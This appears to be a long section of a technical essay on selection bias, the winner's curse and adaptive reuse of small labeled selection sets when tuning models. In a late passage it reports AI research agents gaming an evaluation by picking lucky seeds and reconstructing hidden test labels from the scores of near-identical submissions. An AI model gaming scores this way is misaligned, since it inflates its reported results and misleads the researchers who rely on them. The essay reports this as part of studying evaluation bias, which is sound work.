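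On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, the flexible version did better on the selection criterion, with a squared error of 37.0 against 42.6 for the simple version. But on test data its error rate was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. The flexible version was significantly better on only one of the 13 datasets. With so many settings to adjust, the search had found combinations that fit chance patterns in a small sample.

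Cawley and Talbot ran a simulation with 64 training items. The estimated error fell with every step of the search, while the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. They also ran a test closer to a developer's situation, fixing the training data and choosing two settings with a separate validation set. Different validation sets of 64 items led to models that ranged from badly underfitted to badly overfitted. With 256 items, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones.

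Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance is at least as important in a selection criterion as being unbiased. A shared error, such as overestimating every configuration by 5 points, doesn't affect the ranking, but idiosyncratic errors that vary by 5 points from one configuration to the next can produce a bad ranking even if they average out to zero.

The winner's curse can also distort comparisons between training methods. If a researcher tries 200 configurations of a new method and 20 of an old one, and both sets have the same average and spread, the new method's best score with 100 labels will be about 3.2 points higher, according to the table. The true difference between the two winners will be about 1 point, entirely because the researcher tried more configurations of the new method. Cawley and Talbot found a similar problem in a widely used benchmark procedure that tuned settings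 on several of the dataset's splits before testing. On the heart data, it lowered the measured error of kernel ridge regression by 1.0 point but that of a rival classifier by only 0.3. Across the 13 datasets, using this procedure only for kernel ridge regression made it look significantly better than two rivals, although a fair procedure found no significant difference.

### Shrinking the winner's score

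A developer who knows the reliability $r$ can estimate the winner's true accuracy by taking the average score and adding $r$ times the winner's lead over that average. If the 20 configurations average 78% on 100 labels, the winner scores 85%, and $r$ is 0.31, the corrected estimate is 78 + 0.31 × 7 = 80.2%. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the estimate towards the average.

Smith and Winkler recommend the same remedy in Bayesian terms. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the true values and updates it with the scores. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that its author also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the data help determine the prior, in a paper on multilevel decision trees published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

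Shrinkage reduces overstatement but usually not regret. When every configuration has the same reliability, shrinking all their scores leaves their order unchanged. The order can change if some configurations have had more labels than others. In the running example, a score based on only 25 labels has a reliability of 0.1, so an 8-point advantage shrinks to 0.8 points. A 4-point advantage based on 400 labels shrinks to 2.6, and that configuration is the better choice. (If the two sets of items differ, their shared errors don't cancel, which adds further uncertainty.)

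The developer also has to estimate the spread $s$. Subtracting the idiosyncratic variance $e^2$ from the variance of the observed scores gives an estimate of $s^2$. If 20 scores have a variance of 13 squared points and $e^2$ is 9, the estimate is 4. But the variance of only 20 scores is uncertain by about 4 squared points, so the data are consistent with anything from no real differences between configurations to a reliability of almost 0.5. Shrinkage based on so few configurations is therefore a rough correction.

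Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulated experiments and found that the best one depends on the goal. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another, gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value when the options were similar, but the uncorrected score did best when the differences were large. To minimize regret, they recommend choosing the option with the highest uncorrected score whenever the options differ at all. A developer can follow this advice by ranking configurations on all the selection labels and correcting only the number reported for the winner.

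Comparing against a default configuration needs more care, because even a single challenger may win only by luck. Hu and Tang consider one challenger whose true accuracy is below the default's by one standard deviation of the comparison's noise. It appears better about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured difference is too favorable to it by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the challenger is truly 3 points worse, and when it wins, the comparison overstates its accuracy relative to the default by about 4.6 points on average.

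A developer can reduce this risk by switching only when an alternative's estimated advantage is still positive after being shrunk towards the average for all alternatives. In the earlier example, where alternatives were 5 points worse on average, an alternative would need a measured lead of more than 5 × 9/4, or about 11 points, even if the developer knew the default's accuracy exactly. Hu and Tang tested a rule of this kind on individual decisions with 16 fresh items. Always accepting the apparent improvement lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, and their rule did 0.77 points better. It helped mainly by rejecting more changes, and about half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

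### Hu and Tang's check of the model

Hu and Tang tested the selection model on Qwen language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for a task, producing four new versions each round. The researchers scored every version, including the rejected ones, on 600 held-out items, which gave a good estimate of its true effect. The nine settings differed in model, task and the software that ran the model, and each had 55 to 152 candidate versions.

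They then split the 600 items at random, using between 8 and 256 of them as a selection set and the rest to estimate true accuracy. In each round, they found the version that did best on the selection items and measured its advantage over the round's average, first on the selection items and then on the remaining items. They divided the second advantage by the first. If the model is right, this ratio should equal the reliability. They repeated the procedure with 200 random splits.

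The predicted and observed ratios differed by 0.064 on average under the Gaussian model. When Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution of true effects with the effects they had observed, the average difference fell to 0.034. With 16 selection items, the winner's true advantage was 1 to 51% of its measured advantage. The range is wide partly because the spread of the candidates' true accuracies was 0.6 points in one setting and over 8 in another. With 16 labels, the running example would have a reliability of about 7%, which is within this range.

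This is good evidence that the formula has the right form, but weaker evidence that a developer could use it to make predictions, because Hu and Tang calculated the spread from the same held-out data. When they instead estimated the reliability using only information available during a run, the average error in the ratio rose to 0.10. With 16 items, the winners' measured advantages were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinking them brought the average error within 0.6 points of zero. But the reliability estimate from any one run was imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

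In a further test, they used the distribution of true effects from separate pilot runs to predict the overstatement of 72 changes. Other runs had accepted these changes in their first round, before any reuse of the selection set. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points and the prediction was 9.0. With 64 items, the figures were 3.2 and 3.8. The errors were larger in some individual settings. In one, the prediction was 7.0 points and the observed value was 12.9, though that comparison rested on only four accepted changes.

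Hu and Tang's experiment with MIPROv2, an existing tool for improving instructions, is closer to choosing among finished students because the tool selects from a largely fixed pool. On TREC, a question classification task, the selected instruction improved true accuracy by 5.8 points when the tool used 16 validation items and by 11.4 when it used 256. On Banking77, a customer message classification task, the tool reported a gain of 5.0 points with 16 items, but its selected instructions were 1.6 points worse than the original.

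The model predicted an overstatement of 7.7 points for that Banking77 case, where 6.6 was observed, but 9.0 points for TREC, where 5.5 was observed. Hu and Tang point to tied scores, which a normal distribution doesn't allow for, as a reason for the error on TREC. With 16 items, scores can change only in steps of 6.25 points, and in some runs six to nine candidates shared the top score.

None of these experiments trained students on weak labels. The formula should still apply to such students, since it depends only on true accuracies and scoring errors, but the spread of accuracies in a new set of students could be very different from the spread among rewritten instructions.

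### When a few configurations are very different

The Gaussian model works poorly when true accuracies have heavy tails, with extreme values more common than in a normal distribution. Hu and Tang found that a few rewrites were catastrophic, and that the Gaussian formula overestimated reliability in settings with heavy tails.

A training search can produce the same pattern if a few runs collapse. Suppose 18 of 20 students are equally accurate and the other two are 10 points worse. The standard deviation of true accuracy is 3 points, so with 100 labels the formula gives a reliability of 0.5. But the two failed students will almost never be picked, and the measured accuracies of the other 18 differ only by luck. The picked student will appear about 6.5 points above the average but will truly be 1 point above it, so only about 0.15 of its apparent lead is real. The developer should remove students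 that have obviously failed before estimating the spread.

An unusually good configuration causes the opposite error. If 19 students are equally accurate and one is 10 points better, the better one will get the highest score about 90% of the time. Its true advantage over the average is 9.5 points, but the Gaussian formula gives a reliability of about 0.35 and would shrink a measured advantage of that size to 3.3 points. Looking at the individual scores can prevent this mistake. If all 20 students were equally accurate, there would be less than a 1% chance that any of them would score 10 points above the average on 100 labels, so a single score that far above a tight cluster probably reflects a real difference.

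## How many labels are enough to choose well among many configurations?

The Gaussian model predicts how good the winning configuration will be on average. But a developer about to commit to an expensive training run may want enough labels to make it very unlikely that the winner is much worse than the best configuration available. Statistical theory can give a number of labels that is enough for any set of configurations, but far fewer have worked in experiments.

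### A guarantee for any set of configurations

Suppose a developer will accept any configuration whose true accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one's, and will tolerate a probability $\alpha$ of ending up with something worse. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a score based on $n$ independent labels can miss the true accuracy by $t$ or more:

$$P(|\text{score} - \text{true accuracy}| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

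Each of the $K$ configurations adds a chance of a large error. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of these errors occurs is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, even when the errors are correlated, as they are when every configuration answers the same items. The probability that at least one of the $K$ scores is off by $t$ or more is therefore at most $2Ke^{-2nt^2}$.

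Now let $t$ be $\varepsilon/2$. If every score is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth, the winner's true accuracy is at most $\varepsilon/2$ below its score. That score is at least as high as the best configuration's score, which in turn is at most $\varepsilon/2$ below the best configuration's true accuracy. The winner is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best. Setting the failure probability to $\alpha$ and solving for the number of labels gives

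$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\alpha}$$

For 20 configurations, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, this is 800 × ln(800), or about 5,300 labels.

Few teams could pay experts for that many answers, but the bound is very pessimistic. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible distribution of scores, so it is loose for most of them. For one student with 80% accuracy and 100 labels, it bounds the chance of an error of 10 points or more at 27%, when the actual chance is under 2%. The calculation also ignores the errors that cancel when configurations are compared on the same items.

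The guarantee assumes that the developer fixed all the candidates before seeing any scores.

### A smaller number from the disagreement rate

A developer who has measured the disagreement rate can do much better. The winner will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best as long as the best configuration outscores every rival that is more than $\varepsilon$ worse. In the worst case, all 19 rivals are just over $\varepsilon$ worse. To keep the total chance of failure below 5%, the chance of losing to each rival must be at most 0.05 / 19, or about 0.26%. Under a normal approximation, the gap must then be 2.79 standard errors, instead of the 1.645 needed for a single pair.

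If pairs disagree on 18% of items, the formula for comparing two configurations gives

$$n = \frac{2.79^2 \times (0.18 - 0.05^2)}{0.05^2} \approx 550$$

For a tolerance of 2 points, the same calculation gives about 3,500 labels. Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account, gives about 930 labels for a tolerance of 5 points without relying on the normal approximation. A cautious developer could treat 550 to 930 labels as the range for the 5-point tolerance.

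The table gives the number of labels needed for 95% confidence. The paired columns assume 18% disagreement.

| Tolerance | Hoeffding, 20 configurations | Hoeffding, 200 configurations | Paired, 20 configurations | Paired, 200 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 33,400 | 44,900 | 3,500 | 5,400 |
| 3 points | 14,900 | 20,000 | 1,550 | 2,400 |
| 5 points | 5,300 | 7,200 | 550 | 860 |
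| 10 points | 1,340 | 1,800 | 130 | 210 |

A team with a fixed label budget can solve the paired formula for the tolerance. For 20 configurations, 100 labels guarantee only that the selected configuration is within about 11 points of the best. With 300 labels the tolerance is about 7 points, and with 1,000 it is just under 4.

### Why the number of configurations matters so little

Increasing the number of configurations from 20 to 200 raises the paired label requirement by a little over half, while reducing the tolerance from 5 points to 2 multiplies it by more than six. The number of configurations has a small effect because the chance of a large error falls exponentially as labels are added. In the Hoeffding bound with a 5-point tolerance, ten times as many configurations multiply the chance of failure by ten, and about 1,840 extra labels offset that increase, whether the search grows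 from 20 to 200 configurations or from 2,000 to 20,000.

The tolerance is squared because halving the difference to be detected takes about four times as many labels, as it does with a single pair.

One consequence is that a developer can tune several settings at once. Ten values for each of four settings make 10,000 combinations, 500 times as many as in the running example. The paired calculation for a 5-point tolerance then requires about 1,400 labels, only two and a half times as many. (Training that many students is another matter.)

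Feng and Simon (2019), in *An analysis of the cost of hyper-parameter selection via split-sample validation*, prove a related result for continuous settings, where there are infinitely many possible configurations and a union bound over them would be useless. They study regression models whose predictions change smoothly as the settings change. Choosing the settings on a validation set adds error in two parts. The first grows roughly in proportion to the number of settings being tuned and shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of validation items. The second shrinks more slowly and matters when even the best candidate is not close to the truth. For simple models with a fixed number of parameters, tuning one more setting adds about as much error as estimating one more parameter.

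Their theorems contain unspecified constants, so they can't be used to calculate how many labels are needed. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for a student that collapses when the learning rate is slightly too high, and it doesn't apply to choices such as the random seed or the loss function. The union bound is the safer guide for those choices.

### Near-best, best and fully ranked

So far the developer has only asked for a configuration close to the best. Finding the best one takes many more labels. If 20 configurations have a spread of 2 points, as in the running example, the best leads the runner-up by about 0.9 points on average. With 18% disagreement, correctly ranking a pair with that gap 95% of the time takes about 5,800 labels, and in many sets of 20 the gap will be smaller.

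A complete ranking needs even more labels, because configurations near the middle of the group are closer together. The tenth and eleventh differ by only about 0.25 points on average, and ordering that pair reliably would take about 80,000 labels. A complete ranking must order all 190 pairs correctly.

The developer has little reason to collect the extra labels needed to separate the best configuration from the runner-up, or to rank the tenth against the eleventh. Choosing the runner-up gives a regret of 0.9 points in this example, and the order of the tenth and eleventh doesn't affect which configuration is deployed. With 550 labels, the Gaussian model gives an average regret of about 0.6 points, far below the guaranteed limit of 5 points. The guarantee has to cover the case where every other configuration is just outside the tolerance, which rarely happens in practice.

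### Early experiments with small validation sets

Researchers tested small selection sets before the term "weak-to-strong training" existed. In the older field of weakly supervised learning, the weak supervisor is usually a collection of hand-written rules, such as one that labels a film review positive if it contains the word "beautiful". Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, examined five training methods from this field on eight English datasets. The tasks included sorting news articles by topic, judging the sentiment of reviews and finding names in text. On the six datasets measured by accuracy, the combined rules labeled between 55% and 81% of items correctly, depending on the dataset.

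Their first experiment compared three ways of choosing the hyperparameters and stopping point. One used a validation set with clean labels, another used the same kind of set labeled by the rules, and the last picked five sets of hyperparameters at random. With clean labels, all five methods produced students that were better than the rules. With weak labels, the students were barely better than the rules and no better than students with random hyperparameters. (Two of the five methods cannot train without a validation set, so the results for random hyperparameters cover only the other three.)

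Weak labels did worse here than in Burns and colleagues' experiments, where stopping on weak labels gave about a third of the available improvement. The difference may come from the supervisors. Keyword rules make the same mistake every time a word appears, and a student can learn to repeat those mistakes on the validation items. But the two experiments also differ in their models, tasks and search ranges, so this explanation is uncertain.

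In their second experiment, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of clean validation items from 5 to 50 per class, or from 50 to 500 sentences for the two name-finding datasets. They used these labels only for selection and repeated each experiment five times. A handful of items was usually enough to produce a student better than the rules. Performance improved up to about 30 items per class, or 200 sentences, and more items helped little after that. Thirty items per class is 60 labels for a yes/no task and 300 for the dataset with ten classes.

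The IMDb film reviews were an exception, as four of the five methods kept improving as the validation set grew. IMDb has only two classes, so even the largest validation set had 100 labels, which may be too few for the gains to level off. On CoNLL-03, one of the name-finding datasets, the size of the validation set had fairly little effect on most methods.

These results don't show that 30 items per class are enough to find the best configuration. Increasing the set from 30 to 50 per class reduces selection noise by only about 23%. In the running example, going from 60 labels to 100 would lower average regret by less than half a point, a difference that could easily go undetected in five repetitions. The search was also narrow, since plain fine-tuning had only three learning rates, the highest two and a half times the lowest, and three warm-up lengths, making nine combinations before counting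 checkpoints. If most of those nine were about equally good, the choice that mattered most would be when to stop training, and a few dozen labels would be enough to avoid the bad stopping points.

Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) had already compared small validation sets with much larger ones in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*. Their method discards the weak labels most likely to be wrong, judging by whether similar items received the same label, and trains on the rest. A developer using it has to choose a checkpoint and the fraction of the data to keep, from 10% to 100%. Lang and colleagues made both choices on seven text datasets, first with the full validation sets, which averaged more than 2,500 items, and then with random samples of 100 items.

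The samples of 100 worked almost as well as the full sets, with accuracy about 0.9 points lower on average over the seven datasets and two pretrained models. Some of the comparisons in that average are weak because the full sets varied greatly in size, and one had only about 200 items. On AGNews, where the full set had 12,000 items, using 100 lowered accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.8 points.

Choosing what fraction of the data to keep helped about as much with 100 validation items as with the full validation sets. It raised accuracy over keeping everything by an average of 2.9 points with 100 items and 2.8 with the full sets. Lang and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy lost by using fewer items to noisier choices between checkpoints. This makes sense if the fraction had large effects while the better checkpoints were close together in accuracy. On some datasets, keeping less of the data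 improved accuracy by 5 points or more, and a sample of 100 can often detect a difference of that size.

In *Losses over Labels*, Sam and Kolter (2022) tested whether a new training method needs more validation data than its rivals because it has two extra hyperparameters. They gave every method between 10 and 100 validation items per class on five text datasets. The new method performed comparably to or better than the others, even with little validation data. This suggests that the small set was still enough to choose well with two more settings, as the logarithm in the guarantee would predict. But the experiment compared methods, so it gives less evidence about how far each choice was from the best.

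Zhu et al. and Lang et al. used language models that are small by current standards, while Sam and Kolter represented each text only by the words it contained. All three studies used rules as the main weak supervisors. Zhu et al. also argue that the clean labels would be more useful as training data, which is a question of how to divide the budget.

### How often tuning goes wrong

More recent evidence comes from published records of many ordinary hyperparameter searches. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalyzed seven collections of these records. They looked for cases where a search found a good configuration, then replaced it with a worse one because the worse one had a better validation score.

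They call this overtuning. At any point in a search, the leader is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is how much worse the final leader truly performs than the leader that truly performed best during the search. Relative overtuning divides this loss by the largest true improvement that any leader achieved over the first configuration tried.

Suppose the default configuration has a true accuracy of 78%. A second configuration with 82% takes the lead, and then a third with 81% replaces it because of a lucky score. Overtuning is 1 point, and relative overtuning is 0.25 because the search lost a quarter of the 4 points it had gained. If the search also tried a configuration with 83% that never led, regret is 2 points but overtuning is still 1. Overtuning can never exceed regret, because regret compares the winner with every configuration tried and overtuning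 compares it only with earlier leaders.

About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. In about 10%, relative overtuning was above 1, meaning the final choice was worse than the configuration the search started with. These percentages exclude the roughly 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001. In some of those, no later leader was better than the first configuration, so the search could only do harm. The share of harmful searches among all searches may therefore be higher than 10%.

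One collection showed almost no overtuning, while two others showed it in over half of their searches and severe overtuning in more than 15%. To find out why, Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to 14,400 searches from one of the worse collections. Each search tried 500 random configurations on a dataset of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 items.

Their estimates imply that the odds of overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for elastic net, a simple linear method. Using 5,000 items instead of 500 roughly halved the odds. Repeated cross-validation, which scores each configuration on many different splits of the data, reduced the odds by almost 40% compared with a single split. Longer searches overtuned more often, but the effect leveled off before the searches ended.

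The same data suggest what to expect from a selection set of about 100 labels. With 500 items and a single 80/20 split, the validation set had 100 items. When the searches optimized accuracy, the average regret estimated from the fitted models ranged from 1.1 points for elastic net to 2.3 for a neural network, and the winning score overstated true accuracy by 3 to 5 points. With 1,000 validation items, regret was between about 0 and 1.3 points, although those searches also had ten times as much training data. These estimates are approximate because the fitted models simply add up the effect of each factor, but a regret of 1 to 2 points with a larger overstatement is what we would expect from the Gaussian model.

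A developer who has a sensible default should take the 10% figure seriously. The risk of choosing a configuration worse than the default is greatest when the selection set is small and the default is already good, because the scores are noisy and there is little room for improvement.

### How bias grew with the number of candidates

*Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) measures how selection bias changes as a search gets longer. Their program, Orcetra, searches for a good model for tabular data under a short time limit. It originally chose the model with the best test score, which made it look better than two established rivals. In a corrected version, Orcetra chose by validation score, but the researchers also recorded every candidate's test score.

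For each of 58 classification datasets, they found the highest test score among the first n candidates and subtracted the test score of the candidate they would have chosen using the validation data. The average difference was 0.11 points with 2 candidates, 0.13 with 10 and 0.27 with 80. Increasing the number of candidates fortyfold therefore made this bias only about two and a half times as large.

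The curve is less certain than it looks from those three numbers. It dips in places, and only a minority of searches were long enough to reach 80 candidates. The August 2026 preprint still has placeholders for some of its figures. The difference also combines luck in the highest test score with the real accuracy lost when validation picked a worse candidate.

A common rule of thumb multiplies the standard error of one score by $\sqrt{2\ln K}$. It predicted an average bias of 1.3 points, about five times what Zhang and Zhao measured. They attribute most of the gap to the candidates sharing test items, so much of the error cancels. Part of it comes from a difference in definitions, because the rule measures the winner's lead over an average candidate rather than over one that validation had already chosen well.

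A developer with a few hundred labels should not expect a bias as small as 0.27 points. The median test set in the original benchmark had 6,000 items. With 100 items, the random error in each comparison would be nearly eight times as large.

Results also vary a lot around the average. In a similar comparison on 79 datasets, choosing by test score gained nothing on two-thirds of them, because the model chosen by validation score had an equally good test score. The largest gain on any dataset was 3.25 points.

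### Rejecting bad configurations and ordering good ones

By the paired calculation, it takes 550 labels to get within 5 points of the best of 20 configurations, but Lang and colleagues lost about a point with 100 labels. These results are compatible because the calculation ensures that a 5-point loss is rare even in the worst case, while the experiment measured an average over candidates that happened to be easier to tell apart.

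Suppose a developer is choosing among 20 students. Five have failed and are 20 points worse than the best, ten are 6 points worse, and five are good, with true accuracies spread evenly over 1 point. Any two students disagree on about 18% of items, or more if one of them has failed. With 100 labels, the student that scores highest is almost never a failed one, and it is one of the five good ones about 95% of the time. But it is the very best only about one time in four, hardly more often than a random pick from the good five would be. Average regret is about 0.7 points.

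With 400 labels, the winner is almost certain to be one of the good five, but the chance that it is the very best rises only to about 30%. Average regret falls to about 0.4 points. Most of the benefit came from the first 100 labels, which removed 15 bad candidates. The next 300 mainly removed the remaining risk of picking a mediocre one, and thousands more would have helped only to rank students whose differences hardly matter.

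This pattern would produce the plateau that Zhu and colleagues saw. It also fits the results of Lang and colleagues, where 100 items worked as well as thousands for a choice with large effects but worse for choosing between similar checkpoints. A plateau means that the remaining candidates perform similarly, or that any further gains are too small for the experiment to detect. The number of labels needed to reach it depends on the candidates, so "30 per class" may not hold beyond those eight datasets.

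Weak-to-strong students could be easier or harder to choose between, depending on how much their accuracy varies. If many have badly overfitted to the supervisor's errors, those will be easy to reject. If a robust loss has made them all perform similarly, even 1,000 labels may not separate them, but a wrong choice will also lose little accuracy.

Researchers who have already trained a few dozen weak-to-strong students on a task with plentiful ground truth could test this without further training. They could draw random selection sets of 25, 50, 100 or 400 items, choose the best student on each set, and measure its accuracy on the remaining items. Hu and Tang used this kind of resampling for rewritten instructions. A developer could do the same on a similar task with known answers before paying experts to label the real one. The results would show roughly when extra labels are no longer worth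 their cost, provided that the students differ from one another by similar amounts on both tasks.

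## What happens when the same labels are used again and again?

The guarantees for choosing among many configurations assume that the developer fixed the whole list before scoring any of them. But developers often score a few students, notice that a lower learning rate helped, and design the next few accordingly. This is adaptive reuse, where earlier scores on the selection set influence which configurations the developer scores on it next.

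### Building a configuration from earlier scores

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies once an entry depends on earlier scores, because the entrant built it partly from the labels used to score it.

As an extreme example, suppose a developer has 100 yes/no labels and 100 models that guess at random, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. The best of them will score about 62%, which is the winner's curse from a single round. The developer then builds one more model by reversing the answers of every model that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote of all 100. This combined model scores about 79% on the same labels, although it still guesses at random on new items. Its score is higher because each model agrees with the labels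 about 54% of the time after the reversals, and the vote combines these small advantages.

For a fixed list of 101 models, the union bound puts the chance of an error that large at about 1 in 100,000. The bound doesn't apply here because the developer built the last model after seeing the scores. A vote of 25 random models would score about 66%, so using four times as many nearly doubles the error. Blum and Hardt note that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, whereas for a fixed list it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models.

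Developers build ensembles from the students that scored best, and some of an ensemble's apparent improvement can come from luck, as it can in a vote among random guessers.

### Counting what the developer has learned

The developer can repair the guarantee by counting every configuration they might have trained. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if everything the developer has learned from the labels fits in $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ possible histories. Each history leads to one next configuration, so a union bound over all these configurations works even though the developer trains only a few.

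The number of labels needed then depends on how much the developer sees after each configuration. The table applies this argument to 20 configurations trained one after another, using the Hoeffding calculation with a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence.

| What the developer learns after each configuration | Configurations that might have been trained | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 20 | 5,300 |
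| Yes or no, stopping if there is a fourth yes | 6,195 | 9,900 |
| Yes or no | About 1 million | 14,000 |
| The exact score | More than $10^{99}$ | 188,000 |

The "yes or no" could answer any question about the score, such as whether the student reached 80%. The second row needs fewer labels than the third because rare yes answers leave far fewer possible histories.

These numbers are enough for even the worst possible search, and ordinary searches cause much less overfitting. Blum and Hardt examined submissions to a real competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, and found little overfitting. The errors on the ordinary leaderboard were generally within the range they would expect from sampling alone. The entrants were trying to make accurate predictions, not to exploit the labels, and most of their changes probably had little to do with chance patterns in the scores.

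A developer can still learn from earlier results without seeing 20 separate scores. If they train 20 configurations, find out only which one scored highest, and then design 20 more, each of the 20 possible winners could lead to a different second batch. At most 20 + 20 × 20 = 420 configurations could therefore have been trained. The guarantee then requires about 7,800 labels, compared with 5,900 for 40 configurations fixed from the start.

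### Early stopping and seeds

Dwork and colleagues list checking a stopping condition among the ways researchers reuse data. Suppose the last ten checkpoints of a run all have a true accuracy of 80%, and any two disagree on 8% of items. With 100 labels, the highest-scoring checkpoint will appear about 3 points better than the average of the ten. If the developer compares it with another run where they scored only the final checkpoint, the first run will have a false advantage of about 3 points.

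A search becomes adaptive when a score changes the training that follows, as when the developer lowers the learning rate because the selection score has stopped improving, or starts the next run from the best checkpoint. Early stopping alone doesn't make a search adaptive. With the seed and data order fixed, a stopping rule only picks one of the checkpoints that the full run would have produced, so the developer can count all ten as candidates and use the bound for a fixed list.

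Rerunning a recipe with a new seed can also add a comparison that nobody records. Suppose recipes A and B are equally good, but a developer hopes B will win. If B loses, the developer reruns it once and keeps the higher of its two scores. If the scores differ only by chance, B will win two-thirds of the time. The developer may remember comparing only two runs, even though B was often run twice.

### Loops that reuse one selection set

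Hu and Tang pre-registered their hypotheses in a dated plan, then measured the effect of reusing the same labels. Qwen2.5 models again rewrote their own instructions, this time for TREC, Banking77 and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Because this is prompt optimization rather than weak-to-strong training, the study is evidence about repeated selection but not about how much weak-to-strong students would differ.

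Each run had 20 rounds. In each round, the best of four new versions replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on the selection set. Hu and Tang call this greedy acceptance. The selection set stayed the same throughout. They measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items. The examples of mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so changing the size of the selection set changed only the scoring.

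The table gives the results of greedy acceptance in percentage points, averaged over eight runs.

| Model and task | Held-out gain: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Overstatement: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
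| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, but not clearly on GSM8K (p = 0.48), where no method gained much. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items had a reported gain of 12.5 points but ended slightly worse than they started.

Most of the overstatement appeared early. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten, after subtracting the starting instruction's own error. Hu and Tang suggest an explanation they call lock-in. When an instruction wins partly by luck, its score is too high, and later versions must beat that score to replace it. This would limit the growth of the overstatement, but it could also cause the loop to reject real improvements. Their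 data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

In a separate experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, Hu and Tang started the loop from a competent instruction, which is closer to the position of a developer who already has a sensible default. In the four planned runs, the reported gains with 16 items were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8. There was little left to gain, so luck made up nearly all of the reported improvement with the smaller sets.

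### Stricter rules for accepting a change

An obvious response is to require more evidence before replacing the current configuration. Hu and Tang tried three rules of this kind in the pre-registered study. The first was McNemar's test at the 5% level. The second, select-then-confirm, picked the best version on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used results from a pilot run to shrink each version's apparent gain.

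None of these rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average and the pilot-based rule 2.1 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. Using McNemar's test lost 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. With so few items, a new version can pass the test only if it wins at least five disagreements and loses almost none. Only two changes passed in eight runs with the smaller model.

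McNemar's test reduced the overstatement on TREC with the smaller model from 17.3 points to 5.9, mainly because it stopped the loop from changing much. A separate set of labels is a better choice for a developer who needs a better student, since it can correct the overstatement without blocking the improvement. Drawing a new selection set each round didn't raise the final gain either, but Hu and Tang tried this in only one setting with three runs.

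### Automated researchers with unlimited scores

The most direct evidence from weak-to-strong training comes from the AI agents that Wen and colleagues studied. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for human-tuned methods, but they could score their methods on the test set without limit, which turned it into a validation set.

Some agents exploited the scores in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Besides picking lucky seeds, they worked out some of the hidden labels by comparing the scores of nearly identical submissions. When two submissions differ in only one answer, their exact scores can reveal whether that answer is right, so a service that returns exact scores gradually reveals the labels.

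Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed this behavior only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of research. With a looser limit, the behavior continued, and the agents planned their submissions more carefully.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports results for the two methods tested on other datasets. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it scored about double the human-tuned baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. A PGR of 0.94 on another task is hard to explain by luck with the chat labels, so the best method probably does improve on the baselines. But its PGR of 0.47 on coding shows that its success on chat was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

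The half-point gain in Anthropic's production training is harder to interpret. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues, it used a method that had reached 0.78 on chat, not the one that reached 0.97. They suspect they did not get a strong enough signal from the production model, so the trial gives little information about how much of the 0.97 came from reusing the test labels.

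### A confirmation set

The simplest remedy is a confirmation set, used once at the end. Its score is unbiased however long or adaptive the search was.

Hu and Tang tested this by scoring the starting instruction and a late one on items that the loop had never used. In runs with 16 selection items, the loop overstated its gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. Measuring the gain on 64 unused items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points, and 128 items reduced it to 4.4.

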